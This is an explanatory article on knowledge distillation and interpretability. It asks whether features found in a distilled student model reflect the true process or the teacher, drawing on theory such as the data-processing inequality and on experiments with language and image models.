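# Does interpreting a distilled model reveal the world or its teacher?

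## How models learn from other models, and where a student's features can come from

Knowledge distillation is the training of one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers of language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, distil large models into small ones because small ones cost less to run. Weather scientists do something similar when they train a neural network on the output of a physical simulation, which acts as the teacher. In both cases the teacher's outputs are meant to describe something beyond the teacher (the true process), such as the answer to a sum or tomorrow's air pressure. Researchers who look inside a student often hope to learn about the true process, but what they find may reflect the teacher instead.

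An example of this difficulty began in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that writes out long working before it answers, together with several small students. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, started as Meta's general-purpose model Llama-3.1-8B and was then trained further on R1's answers. The student backtracks: partway through a solution it writes "Wait" and tries another route. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for an internal cause. They took the student's activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer for each token, averaged them over the positions about eight to thirteen tokens before a backtrack, and subtracted the overall average. Adding the resulting direction to the student's activations made it backtrack more.

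Then they repeated the calculation with the original Llama reading the same text. The resulting direction was similar to the first (a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated), and it worked about as well in the student. Neither direction produced any backtracking in Llama itself. A researcher who finds a feature, meaning a direction or pattern in the activations that stands for something identifiable, therefore has to decide what it reflects. It could reflect mathematics problems, where rechecking helps, or R1's style, or DeepSeek's selection of R1's answers, or something Llama already had.

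### Soft and hard labels

Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the teacher assigns the probabilities below to the possible answers. The numbers and the two candidate students are invented.

| Answer | Teacher | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Sydney | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Melbourne | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Other | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

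A soft label is the teacher's whole column of probabilities. Google's report *Gemma 2* (2024) gives the usual training rule, which is to minimise −Σ P_T(x) log P_S(x), where P_T is the teacher's probability for token x in its context and P_S is the student's. With natural logarithms, student A scores 0.77 and student B scores 1.40, so training on soft labels pushes a student towards A. A has perfect fidelity, meaning closeness to the teacher. But the capital is Canberra, and B has the lower true error, meaning distance from the true process. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) note that a teacher only approximates the distribution its users care about. They call it "teacher hacking" when training moves a student closer to its teacher and further from the truth.

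A hard label is a single answer. If the developer always takes the teacher's likeliest answer, the label is "Canberra" and training now favours B. If the developer samples from the teacher, about one label in four is "Sydney", and averaging many samples recovers the soft label. Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, state this equivalence exactly but warn that it holds for unlimited data. With finite data and a small student, the two kinds of label can lead to different models. They also found that adding hard labels to soft ones raised benchmark scores, although the student matched its teacher less closely on text the teacher had written. The gain came from text the student had written itself, where the mixture made the student drift less from the teacher. A fidelity figure should therefore be reported with whether the teacher or the student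 wrote the text it was measured on.

Practical limits often determine whether a student learns from hard or soft labels. Companies that sell access to a model usually provide its answers but not its full probabilities, so outsiders work with hard labels. Soft labels also take up a lot of space. Hugging Face's *Distilling 100B+ Models* counts roughly 150 million values for one sample of a thousand tokens, so developers usually approximate them.

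Soft labels may change the student's internals as well as its answers. In *What Do Students Learn?* (2026), image classifiers trained on soft labels used fewer features per image than classifiers trained without a teacher. The paper attributes this to soft labels suppressing rare features and favouring common ones. If so, part of what a researcher finds in such a student comes from the form of the labels, regardless of their content.

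### What the teacher supplies

In the mildest form of distillation, the student reads text or images that people made, and the teacher supplies only the labels. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report by the French company Mistral AI, documents such a case in detail. Mistral trained models of 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters on text and on text mixed with images, to match the probabilities of its older 24-billion-parameter model, Mistral Small 3.1. The company tried blending in the ordinary objective of predicting the actual next token, but found that the teacher's probabilities alone worked better. Google does something close to this. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) describes the pretraining of Google's Gemma 3 as distillation, and the Gemma Team's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) says the newer models' pretraining was similar, which suggests that they are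 students too.

In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) note the "growing use" of distillation in training leading models, including Google's and Meta's. Their experiments show that a student trained on real inputs can still get a distorted view of the world. They trained students on an equal mix of real next tokens and teacher probabilities. For the facts the teacher was least sure of, this pushed students towards the correct token only about half as strongly as ordinary training does. Teachers were surer about mathematics and instructions than about general web text, so students improved at reasoning but, when distillation came late in training, fell behind at recalling facts.

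In the second arrangement, the teacher writes the text itself, and the student trains on this synthetic data. DeepSeek's students were trained this way. Someone else may have written the question, but the teacher wrote nearly everything after it. *LLM Encoder vs. Decoder* (2025) quotes a model card saying that one of these students trained on 800,000 curated examples. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a data set of about that size, with 804,745 samples averaging more than 5,000 tokens each, about half of them mathematics. If this is the same set, the student had more than one teacher. The 600,000 or so reasoning samples came from an intermediate version of R1, and the remaining 200,000 drew largely on material from another DeepSeek model, V3.

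Developers commonly use synthetic data after pretraining, but nobody has a good count of how often. News Made Clear's *Chinese developers use US AI models to train domestic systems, Reuters reports* (2026) relays a Reuters review that found Chinese developers training on American models' outputs, and describes the extent of the practice as uncertain. Radar Digital's *China expands use of US AI models for training* (2026) goes further and describes the practice as industrial in scale, citing an investigation of more than 300 documents. Some distillation is unintentional. Guo and colleagues left synthetic data out of the pretraining of V3's base model, then found that some of the web pages they had collected contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. Any model trained on recent web pages may therefore have learned from several other models without its developers choosing them.

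The third arrangement is the emulator, a fast learned model that imitates a slower simulator or a data set made with one. In *Machine Learning for Climate Physics and Simulations*, Lai, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2024) describe emulators as models that fit the data without solving the equations of physics. They report that by 2022–2023 weather emulators forecast as well as the best physical models or better, with a fraction of the computation. These emulators are usually trained on a reanalysis, a record of past weather that is complete at every grid point. Stations, balloons and satellites leave gaps, so forecasting centres produce this record by running a physical weather model over past decades and repeatedly correcting it with the available observations, a procedure called data assimilation. The reanalysis stays close to the actual weather where observations were dense, but is mostly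 the physical model's output where they were sparse, such as over remote oceans decades ago. The data don't show the student which values are which.

A surrogate is a simpler model, such as a small decision tree, fitted to a complicated model's outputs to explain that model. It is built the same way as a distilled student, but its user wants to learn about the teacher, including its errors. A feature that would mislead a climate scientist could therefore be useful to someone using a surrogate.

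### Looking inside a student

Researchers can train a probe to find out whether a model's activations carry some quantity, such as the temperature over Paris or the truth of a sentence. A probe is a small model, often a single linear formula, that predicts the quantity from the activations. Researchers have to choose that quantity in advance, which they don't have to do with a sparse autoencoder. This is a network that reconstructs activations by combining a few features from a large learned dictionary. Its training includes a penalty that grows with the number or strength of active features. People or other language models then label each feature by inspecting the text that activates it. Crosscoders extend the method to two models at once and show which features the models share.

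Finding a feature doesn't show that the model uses it. Researchers can test this with ablation, which means setting a feature or component to zero and measuring how the output changes. They can also add a steering vector, as in the backtracking experiment. With enough such tests, they can sometimes isolate a circuit, a set of components that together carry out a particular computation. One well-known circuit is a pair of attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between tokens) that together copy a pattern from earlier in the text.

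The distinction between information that can be read from a model and information the model uses matters a great deal for students. *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (Baek and Tegmark, 2025) compares DeepSeek's students with the Qwen models they started from. Ablating features that fired on words such as "Wait" and "Therefore" sharply lowered the scores for those words in the distilled model but hardly changed them in the original, though some of the original's features also fired in passages of reasoning. Baek and Tegmark interpret this to mean that the original merely registers the word "wait" when it appears in the text. A probe for self-correction might well succeed on both models, but it would describe a working mechanism only in the distilled one.

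The reverse mismatch also occurs. Ward and colleagues' direction reliably steers the student but is a poor probe, because it is present in the activations nearly all the time and does not line up well with the moments when the student backtracks. They suspect that it is one of several signals that act together. They also compared it with cruder interventions. Random noise alone made the student write "Wait" somewhat more often, but the direction had a clearly larger effect.

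### Four sources

A student's feature can come from the true process, from the teacher's errors and habits, from the choice of prompts and filters, or from the student's own starting weights and architecture.

In the Canberra example, the teacher's 0.25 for Sydney combines two of these in the single number the student receives. The link between Sydney and Australia is a fact about the world, since Sydney is the country's largest city, but treating Sydney as a serious candidate for the capital is the teacher's error. Habits are harder to spot than errors because they can't be checked against an answer key. R1 tends to reason in the first person, as "I", where its predecessor R1-Zero preferred "we" or no pronoun. This was DeepSeek's choice. Annotators rewrote sample solutions in a conversational style, and a language model then produced more in the same style. Guo and colleagues warn that R1's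 "vivid" reasoning mainly reflects such engineering. An "inner monologue" feature found in one of R1's students would therefore reflect, at least partly, an editorial decision made two models earlier.

Developers can filter a teacher's output before training a student on it, so selection can explain why the student has or lacks a feature. For the reasoning samples, DeepSeek kept only correct answers and removed working that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. R1, the teacher, is prone to mixing languages, so a student's single-language working is poor evidence about its teacher. Google's filter for Gemma 4 removes examples of "mistaken self-identification", in which a model gives a wrong account of what it is. Selection may also help a student outperform its teacher. Mistral's 14-billion-parameter student scored 67.6 on a mathematics benchmark where its teacher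 scored 55.8, and the mix of training text is one plausible reason.

DeepSeek's published scores give a rough idea of the student's own contribution. On a set of 2024 competition problems, the student built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model got 55.5% right, and the one built on the slightly larger Llama got 50.4%. A student's width also affects which features it can hold. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (2026) estimates that the features of Pythia-410M, a small open language model, would need between 1,065 and 1,186 dimensions to avoid overlapping, and the model has 1,024. A narrower student has to overlap them more or drop some, and it loses least by dropping those that matter least to the teacher's output. If a researcher later finds these features missing, their absence reflects the student's size.

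These sources mix, sometimes by design. Mistral got its students' starting weights by pruning the teacher, which means cutting out layers and dimensions, and then trained the students on the teacher's probabilities. If such a student shares a feature with its teacher, it may have learned the feature in training or kept it from the teacher's weights. Shared starting weights also matter for subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from data unrelated to that trait.

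The backtracking direction probably draws on all four sources. It was already present in Llama, training on R1's outputs led the student to use it, DeepSeek's filter kept solutions in which backtracking had led to a correct answer, and checking is useful in mathematics. Ward and colleagues' comparison with the original Llama isolates only the effect of the starting weights, and only for one student. The other three sources were combined in one training set. To separate them, a researcher would need either a second student with the same starting weights and prompts but answers from a different teacher (a teacher swap), or a task in which the truth is known independently of any teacher.

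## What theory says a student can learn about the world from a teacher

In a real student, the four sources are mixed together. A theorist can write the true process, the teacher and the student as formulas and calculate what each one contributes. The simplest arrangement is a chain in which the true process shapes the teacher, the teacher produces outputs, and the student learns only from those outputs.

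### What the chain rules out

A result called the data-processing inequality limits what can pass along such a chain. It uses mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how much knowing B reduces uncertainty about A on average. Let W be the unknown state of the world, D the teacher's outputs and Z the trained student. Then

I(W; Z) ≤ I(W; D).

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, give a short proof. The information that D and Z jointly carry about W is the same whichever of the two comes first:

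I(W; D) + I(W; Z | D) = I(W; Z) + I(W; D | Z).

The bar means "for someone who already knows". Training computes the student from the outputs, so someone who has the outputs learns nothing more about the world from the student, and I(W; Z | D) is zero. Since I(W; D | Z) can't be negative, the inequality follows. Random starting weights don't change this, because they are unrelated to W.

If two possible worlds would have led to the same teacher outputs, no student at the end of the chain can tell them apart, however large it is or however long it trains. But the inequality doesn't stop a student from being more accurate than its teacher. A teacher that swaps yes and no in every correct answer is always wrong but keeps all the information, and a student that swapped the answers back would always be right. To learn to do that, the student would need information from outside the teacher's outputs.

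Few real students depend on the chain alone. Mistral's students were trained on text written by people, and DeepSeek's Llama student started from Meta's pretrained weights. Filtering the teacher's outputs can also add information. Suppose a developer asks the teacher from the Canberra example its question many times and uses an answer key to discard every wrong answer. The student then sees only "Canberra" and learns to give it a higher probability than the teacher did. Li and colleagues account for such cases with an extra term. If S is a signal from outside the chain, the limit becomes I(W; D) + I(W; S | D), so the student can gain at most the information about the world that S adds to the teacher's outputs. An accurate feature in a student may therefore have come from a source other than the teacher.

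The inequality also does not account for how much computation is needed. A puzzle and its solution count as the same information, because a computer with unlimited resources could get from one to the other. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, show how much this leaves out. They trained language models to predict the result of 48 steps of a cellular automaton, a row of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule about their neighbours. They used three rules that are about equally simple to write down, but the models mastered one almost at once, made no progress on another, and on the third kept improving and acquiring structure as training went on.

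They also argue that a learner with limited computation can pick up structure that the generating process doesn't contain. The program for Conway's Game of Life updates single cells. A model without enough compute to simulate every update would do better to track the moving shapes that emerge, such as gliders. A researcher who found a glider feature in an emulator would not find it in the simulator's code, even though the simulator's rules would fully explain it.

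### A perfect copy with the wrong weights

Suppose a river's level y depends equally on rainfall x1 and snowmelt x2, so that y = x1 + x2. Each input has mean zero and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The teacher learns from real river records but receives only x1. Its best linear prediction multiplies x1 by the covariance of y and x1 divided by the variance of x1, which is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The extra half comes from snowmelt, for which rainfall is a partial stand-in. The teacher's error is

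y − 1.5·x1 = x2 − 0.5·x1,

and its mean square is 1 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0.75. Since y has a variance of 3, the teacher explains three quarters of the variation, which many hydrologists would be content with.

The student receives both inputs and learns from the teacher's predictions. Ordinary least squares finds the only weights that reproduce those predictions exactly, (1.5, 0), while the true weights are (1, 1). The student's error is zero when measured against the teacher and 0.75 when measured against the river.

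Someone reading the student's weights would wrongly conclude that snowmelt has no effect on the river and that a unit of rain raises it by 1.5. In fact, if snowmelt rises by one unit while rainfall stays the same, the river rises by one unit, but the student's prediction doesn't change. The usual checks wouldn't reveal this. Removing snowmelt (x2) from the student changes nothing because the student ignores it, which could mislead someone into thinking that snowmelt doesn't affect the river. Testing the student on new data labelled by the teacher gives a perfect score. In another valley, where rain and snowmelt are uncorrelated, the student's error in predicting the river would rise to 1.25, but its score against the teacher would still be perfect.

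The data-processing inequality explains why inspecting the student more cleverly would not help. If the river followed y = a·x1 + b·x2, the teacher would learn the slope a + 0.5·b. The weights (1, 1), (1.5, 0) and (0, 3) all give a slope of 1.5, so all three worlds would produce the same student, including the one in which the teacher is exactly right. Someone who knew how the teacher had been fitted could identify the true weights from a single real measurement. When both inputs equal 2, the teacher predicts 3 but the river is at 4, and only the weights (1, 1) give both that level and a slope of 1.5.

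Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove something similar for linear students with several teachers. They construct two worlds in which all the data without true labels are identical. In one, a student's squared error is 3 lower than its teacher's, and in the other, the same student's error is 1 higher than the same teacher's. Without true labels, any method of guessing whether the student beat its teacher is wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds. Their remedy needs few true labels, however, because the number required to choose well among teachers depends on how many such ambiguities remain and not on the size of the student's representation.

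### Errors the student cannot detect

*Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (Hara and Hino, 2026) extends the argument to nonlinear networks. Its model has a true process t0 (called the "true teacher" in the paper), a teacher t and a student s, each a network with one hidden layer. Every hidden unit of the true process responds to one of two factors, to its own noise, and to a third factor of strength δ that all the units share. The teacher is built the same way but without the shared factor. The student's inputs do contain the shared factor, just as the river student's inputs contain snowmelt.

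They define two errors, with E[·] meaning the average over inputs:

E_ts = ½·E[(t − s)²]  and  E_t0s = ½·E[(t0 − s)²].

E_ts is the student's distance from its teacher and E_t0s its distance from the truth. The gap is Δ = E_t0s − E_ts. For the river student these come to 0, 0.375 and 0.375, because of the factor ½. Writing t0 − s as (t0 − t) + (t − s), squaring it and subtracting (t − s)² gives

Δ = E_t0t + E[(t0 − t)(t − s)],

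where E_t0t is the teacher's own distance from the truth. When the student copies perfectly, t − s is zero and the last term disappears. The student has then inherited its teacher's entire error.

In the central proof, the student receives a fresh input at each training step, and each hidden unit's weights change by an amount proportional to t − s. The true process t0 isn't in this rule, so δ can't affect training. A student therefore learns in exactly the same way and reaches the same E_ts whether its teacher omits nothing or a great deal.

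The true error does depend on δ. It expands to ½·E[t0²] − E[t0·s] + ½·E[s²]. Raising δ increases the first term and does not change the last, while the overlap E[t0·s] shrinks or stays the same, so the error grows. It grows faster when the true process has more hidden units, because the missing factor enters every unit. In Hara and Hino's calculations, E_ts fell to about 0.09 for larger students, while the gap reached about 0.27 for a true process with twelve units and δ = 0.15.

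This exactness is partly due to the design. Hara and Hino define a teacher that stays the same whatever it omits, and the omitted factor is independent of the others. A teacher fitted to real data would usually compensate for the omission, as the river teacher did by raising the weight on rainfall from 1 to 1.5. This is worse for interpretability, because the student then omits snowmelt and also has a distorted weight on rainfall, and neither error shows up in its fidelity to the teacher. E_ts can be low while the true error has stalled or, in teacher hacking, is rising.

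### A teacher that omits something and a student that is too small

A student can also fail because it can't represent a good teacher's answers. Suppose the teacher predicts the river exactly but the student can use only snowmelt. The student learns 1.5·x2, and its true error is again 0.75. The table also includes a teacher that is right on average but adds fresh random noise, with a variance of 0.75, to every answer. That row gives the values the student approaches as the number of labels grows.

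| Teacher's answers | Inputs the student can use | Student's weights | Error against the teacher's answers | Error against the river |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5·x1 | both | (1.5, 0) | 0 | 0.75 |
| x1 + x2 | x2 only | (0, 1.5) | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| x1 + x2 + noise | both | (1, 1) | 0.75 | 0 |

Hara and Hino call the failure in the top row "teacher-miss" and the one below it "capacity-limited". The remedies differ. Enlarging the student does little to correct an omission by the teacher, since in their calculations the gap hardly changed with the student's size. Low fidelity can mean either that the student is too small or that the teacher's answers are noisy, and the noisy teacher's student is the only one in the table with the right weights. A developer could tell these two cases apart by asking the teacher the same question twice, since noise would change the answer, or by training a larger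 student. Neither test would expose the teacher that ignores snowmelt, because it gives the same answer every time and a student of any size can copy it.

A student that is too small may also learn things that are in neither the world nor the teacher. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, study image classifiers that have to withstand small deliberate changes to their inputs. In all sixty training runs, a small network misclassified the same 8,979 training images. The corresponding number for a much larger network was 1,559. They prove, for a simplified student that cannot detect one useful feature, that a teacher that is confident on images with that feature pushes the student to memorise random noise in them. A teacher that is uncertain about those images doesn't have this effect, even though it has learned less. The result concerns only this kind of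 training, but it is a reason to be suspicious of odd features in a student much smaller than its teacher.

### When a student can beat its teacher

The noisy teacher's student beats it by averaging. With 1,000 labels, the student's expected true error is about 2 × 0.75 / 1,000, or 0.0015, against the teacher's 0.75. *Transcendence* (2024) gives a version of this result for models that choose among answers. It considers an expert who answers at random some of the time and correctly otherwise. A student of this expert does better than the expert if it samples at a low temperature, which makes it pick its likeliest answer more often. With several experts, according to *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), the same approach works as long as their errors are uncorrelated. In the Canberra example, a low temperature would turn the teacher's 70% for Canberra into nearly 100%. If the teacher had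 favoured Sydney, a low temperature would have pushed the student towards Sydney instead.

Li and colleagues report a practical case of each kind. They had a language model judge 1,000 responses against lists of requirements, sixteen times each. Only 24% of the responses received the same verdict on every requirement all sixteen times. Training on these verdicts still worked well, which they attribute to the disagreements cancelling out. When training another judge, they accidentally took all the correct example solutions from one family of models and all the incorrect ones from another, so the judge learned to recognise length and style instead of correctness. Rebalancing the sources fixed this, whereas more examples of the same kind would only have reinforced the mistake.

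A teacher trained on a few noisy measurements absorbs their random errors into its weights and then gives the same wrong answer every time, so the errors are no longer random when they reach a student. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse this situation with a linear teacher and a student of the same size and design. The student beats the teacher only when the number of teacher-labelled examples is within a certain range. With too few, it misses the signal, and with too many, it reproduces the teacher's noise. They point to a large study of distilled language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which additional teacher labels eventually eliminated the student's advantage.

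Limiting the number of labels acts here as regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Stopping training early or penalising large weights can have the same effect. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) finds that in one family of simple networks the student's error can scale as the square of its teacher's. Ignoring constants, a teacher error of 0.01 would give a student error of 0.0001. The gain is smaller or absent for other targets and stopping times. *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) shows that a student can almost always improve on a teacher of identical design by training on the right mixture of true labels and the teacher's predictions. This uses no new data, so the improvement comes from using the existing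 data better.

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, put a number on the benefit of copying imperfectly. They show that

student's true error ≤ teacher's true error − student's error against the teacher.

For a guaranteed gain over the teacher, the student must be the closest possible match to the teacher within a set of functions that includes the truth, and the set must contain every mixture of two of its functions. The proof uses a form of Pythagoras' theorem, with the teacher, the student and the truth as the corners of a triangle. A student that copies the teacher perfectly has no guaranteed gain.

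Their result also shows how a student can partly correct a teacher's systematic omission. Suppose a hydrologist builds a student that must give rainfall and snowmelt equal weight, and trains it on the teacher that ignores snowmelt. The closest match is 0.75·(x1 + x2). Its error against the teacher is 0.5625 and its true error is 0.1875, which add up to the teacher's true error of 0.75. The student responds to snowmelt even though its teacher doesn't. But that response comes from the hydrologist's assumption of equal weights, so a researcher would be wrong to treat it as a discovery about rivers. Even a million more labels from the same teacher would leave the weight at 0.75.

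Pretraining can help a language model correct its teacher's errors. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argues that pretraining is what lets a large student recover the truth from a weak teacher's noisy labels, although it accepts that in some simpler models a student can do this from random starting weights. This help is limited when the teacher's bias is systematic. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025), the teacher learns from data in which an irrelevant feature usually accompanies the right answer, as pasture accompanies cows in photographs. If exceptions are as common in the student's data as in the teacher's, the student outperforms its teacher given enough labels. If the proportion of exceptions differs, the student can fail to improve on its teacher even with unlimited labels.

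### From outputs to features

All these results concern a student's outputs. The river student's outputs determine its weights, because it has no hidden layer and only one pair of weights fits. A student with two hidden units, h1 = x1 + x2 and h2 = x1 − x2, could instead output 0.75·h1 + 0.75·h2. Snowmelt cancels, leaving 1.5·x1, so this student also copies the teacher perfectly. Yet h1 equals the river's true level, so a probe for the true level would succeed perfectly, and ablating h2 would cut the true error from 0.75 to 0.1875. A researcher could easily report that the student had discovered the true law and that h2 was interfering with it. But the teacher's answers contain no trace of that law, and another student could produce the same outputs with a single hidden unit equal to x1.

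Large networks leave more room for this. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, start from a known theorem about a broad class of models that includes language models. If two of these models give exactly the same probabilities and use all the dimensions of their last layer, their last-layer activations are the same up to a reversible linear transformation, such as a rotation or a stretch. A linear probe can then read the same information from either model. This isn't guaranteed when the probabilities are only nearly equal. They prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models, the standard measure used in soft-label training, can be arbitrarily small even though no linear transformation aligns their last-layer activations.

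This happens because this measure is barely affected by differences among very unlikely answers, and a model's internal geometry can depend on those differences. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), students trained in the usual way on an image data set came close to their teacher's predictions but lost concepts that a linear probe could read from the teacher. Students trained to match the teacher's logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, kept more of those concepts. The training objective can therefore determine whether a student keeps a teacher's feature, even when the student's predictions look equally good.

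A model's behaviour does not determine its circuits any more than it determines its activations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) tested small networks and found that several incompatible explanations could satisfy the usual standards for a correct one. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports a similar result in Pythia language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, where an automated search returned circuits with different parts that performed the same function. If a student's circuit differs from its teacher's, the difference may therefore reflect only which of several equivalent circuits the search happened to return.

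A researcher therefore needs evidence from inside the student, as well as its error scores, to attribute a feature to the teacher or to the world. One theorem connects a student's internal changes to its teacher's, but it assumes that both start from the same weights. Without such an assumption, the researcher has to combine ablation or steering with either a teacher swap or a task whose ground truth is known.

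## Experiments in which the truth is known

In the river example, the true weights were known because the example set them. Developers of language models have no equivalent, so researchers who want to measure true error need a substitute. Some treat a third model's outputs as the truth. Others use questions with known answers, such as labelled photographs or chess puzzles. Both methods let them compare the student with its teacher and with the truth.

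### Teacher hacking

Tiapkin and colleagues used Flan-T5-XL, a language model with 3 billion parameters, as a stand-in for the truth, which they call the oracle. The teachers and students were smaller models of the same family, with 77 to 800 million parameters, and the tasks were summarising news articles, translating English into German and following written instructions. First, both the teacher and the student trained on the oracle's answers (25,000 for the news articles). Then the student trained on the teacher's full probabilities for a larger set of prompts (200,000), with no more answers from the oracle.

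During this second stage, they tracked the student's distance from the teacher and from the oracle on prompts kept out of training. In teacher hacking, the student gets closer to the teacher but further from the oracle. An overfitted student gets closer to its teacher only on the training prompts, whereas a student that hacks its teacher also gets closer on new prompts, so the usual test on held-out data doesn't detect the hacking.

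Hacking appeared when the teacher wrote one answer per prompt in advance and the student trained on this fixed set for fifty passes. With the 800-million-parameter teacher and a 250-million-parameter student, a plot of the student's distance from the oracle against its distance from the teacher was U-shaped. The student at first moved closer to both models, then moved away from the oracle while still approaching the teacher. This did not happen to students that stopped after one to three passes.

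The effect disappeared when either the teacher or the student wrote new answers for every batch. Even a mixture with 10% new student-written answers stopped the true error from rising. Variety among the prompts also mattered. In one comparison, the researchers kept the number of answers constant but used only a half or a fifth of the prompts, with two or five answers to each. The student's distance to the teacher hardly changed, but it ended up further from the oracle. Translation was an exception, possibly because the sentences were short and similar.

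These comparisons show that diversity is the cause, but not how it works. Plausibly, a student on its thirtieth pass can lower its loss only by fitting the teacher's probabilities more tightly on the same 200,000 answers, including the teacher's peculiarities on them. With new answers, it has to match the teacher's behaviour more generally. That helps because the teacher, being larger, is generally closer to the oracle than the student is, though it doesn't remove the teacher's own errors.

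Tiapkin and colleagues also found a warning sign of hacking that needs no oracle. On a log-log plot, the distance to the teacher falls in a straight line when the student trains on new answers, but with a fixed set the curve departs from that line when hacking begins. They measured only outputs, but a researcher interpreting such a student could use the same sign to choose which saved version to study. A feature that appears only after the curve bends is more likely to be the teacher's.

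### Agreement on repetitive text

In on-policy distillation, now common in training open models, the student writes the text and the teacher supplies probabilities for each token. This is one of the remedies that worked above, but it can fail in another way. When Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen models on mathematics this way in *Mismatch Matters*, the share of answers containing repetitive loops grew from 16.8% to 48.4%, and one answer contained "I hope it is correct" 149 times.

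The teacher doesn't correct these loops because it computes its probabilities from the text so far. Once a phrase has occurred sixteen times, almost any language model will assign a high probability to a seventeenth. In a controlled test, sixteen repetitions cut the divergence between student and teacher by a factor of 63, and when the researchers gave the teacher the beginning of a student's loop, it continued the loop in 93% of cases. The student therefore closely matched the teacher on text that the teacher would probably never have started. The T5 students may have avoided looping because summaries are short, whereas the looping Qwen student's answers averaged more than 22,000 tokens.

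Agreement was also a poor guide to where the student could learn. The student scored 6.9% on mathematics benchmarks after standard on-policy training and 7.2% after training only on the 60% of positions where it agreed most with its teacher. It scored 14.6% after training on the 20% where they agreed least. In *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (2026), the most successful student also agreed least with its teacher (0.57, against 0.63 to 0.78 for the others). But that student used about three times as many teacher tokens, so its success could be due to either the lower agreement or the extra tokens.

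Teachers can also misjudge text that has no loops. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) reports that on some tasks, more than half the time, teachers gave a higher likelihood to reasoning that led to a wrong answer than to reasoning that led to the right one. Larger teachers were only slightly better.

### Students that copy badly

In image classification, students often fail to copy a teacher even when they have the capacity to match it. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained a network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in a hundred categories, and then trained a second network of the same design on the first one's soft labels. On new photographs, the two gave the same top answer less than 80% of the time, even after the researchers enlarged the student's training set with artificial images. As they added images, the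 student's fidelity to its teacher rose but its accuracy fell, because it had been more accurate than its teacher as a result of copying it imperfectly. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, and so more accurate than a single student, fidelity and accuracy rose together.

Their control experiment matters most for interpretability. They trained another student in the same way on an unrelated teacher, then measured how often it agreed with the original teacher. It often agreed nearly as much as the original teacher's own student did, so much of the apparent fidelity must have come from what all these networks had in common, such as correct answers, similar training data and the same design. Without this kind of comparison, someone who finds that a student matches its teacher on 85% of photographs can't tell how much of that agreement was inherited.

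The training procedure caused the poor copying. With a smaller network, agreement even on the training photographs was only 79% after 300 passes and 83% after 5,000, although the teacher's own weights would have given perfect agreement. When Stanton and colleagues started the student 37.5% of the way from random weights to the teacher's final weights, agreement reached almost 100%, but starting it 25% of the way was not enough.

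*On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues, 2023) compared students' and teachers' confidence on individual examples in more than twenty settings. Students usually deviated by exaggerating their teachers' high or low confidence. Image students tended to be even less confident than their teachers on examples where the teachers had low confidence, and many language students were even more confident where their teachers had high confidence.

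They trace this to gradient descent, which learns the strongest patterns in the data first. In linear regression, training for a time t captures a fraction 1 − e^(−λt) of a pattern with strength λ. A student learns from a teacher that has captured only part of each pattern, so the two fractions multiply. Suppose λt is 5 for a strong pattern and 0.5 for a weak one. The teacher captures 99% of the strong pattern and 39% of the weak one, and a student trained for the same time captures 99% and 15%.

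This improves accuracy if the weak patterns are mostly noise. But a real pattern can also be weak, for instance because it is rare. The student then loses it, even though it exists in the world and, to some extent, in the teacher.

### How much data the student has

Copying a teacher helps a student more when the student has less data. Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, trained pairs of identical students, one on true labels and the other on a teacher's soft labels. On CIFAR-100, students given a tenth of the teacher's training data reached 35% accuracy with true labels and 61% with soft labels. With all of the data, they reached 74% and 77%. Softening the true labels without a teacher, by spreading a little probability evenly over the wrong categories, raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, so the advantage came from the information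 in the teacher's probabilities.

Across these data sizes, the distilled students that gained most were also those whose agreement with the teacher increased most, although none reached full agreement. This qualifies the conclusion Stanton and colleagues drew from full-sized data sets. A student with few examples gains a lot by moving towards its teacher, but the gain becomes small as the data grows, and eventually the student does better with true labels.

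Matching the teacher's outputs more closely didn't reliably make a student's internals similar to the teacher's. Distilled image classifiers organised examples more like the teacher than classifiers trained on true labels did, but in language models, distillation often reduced this similarity.

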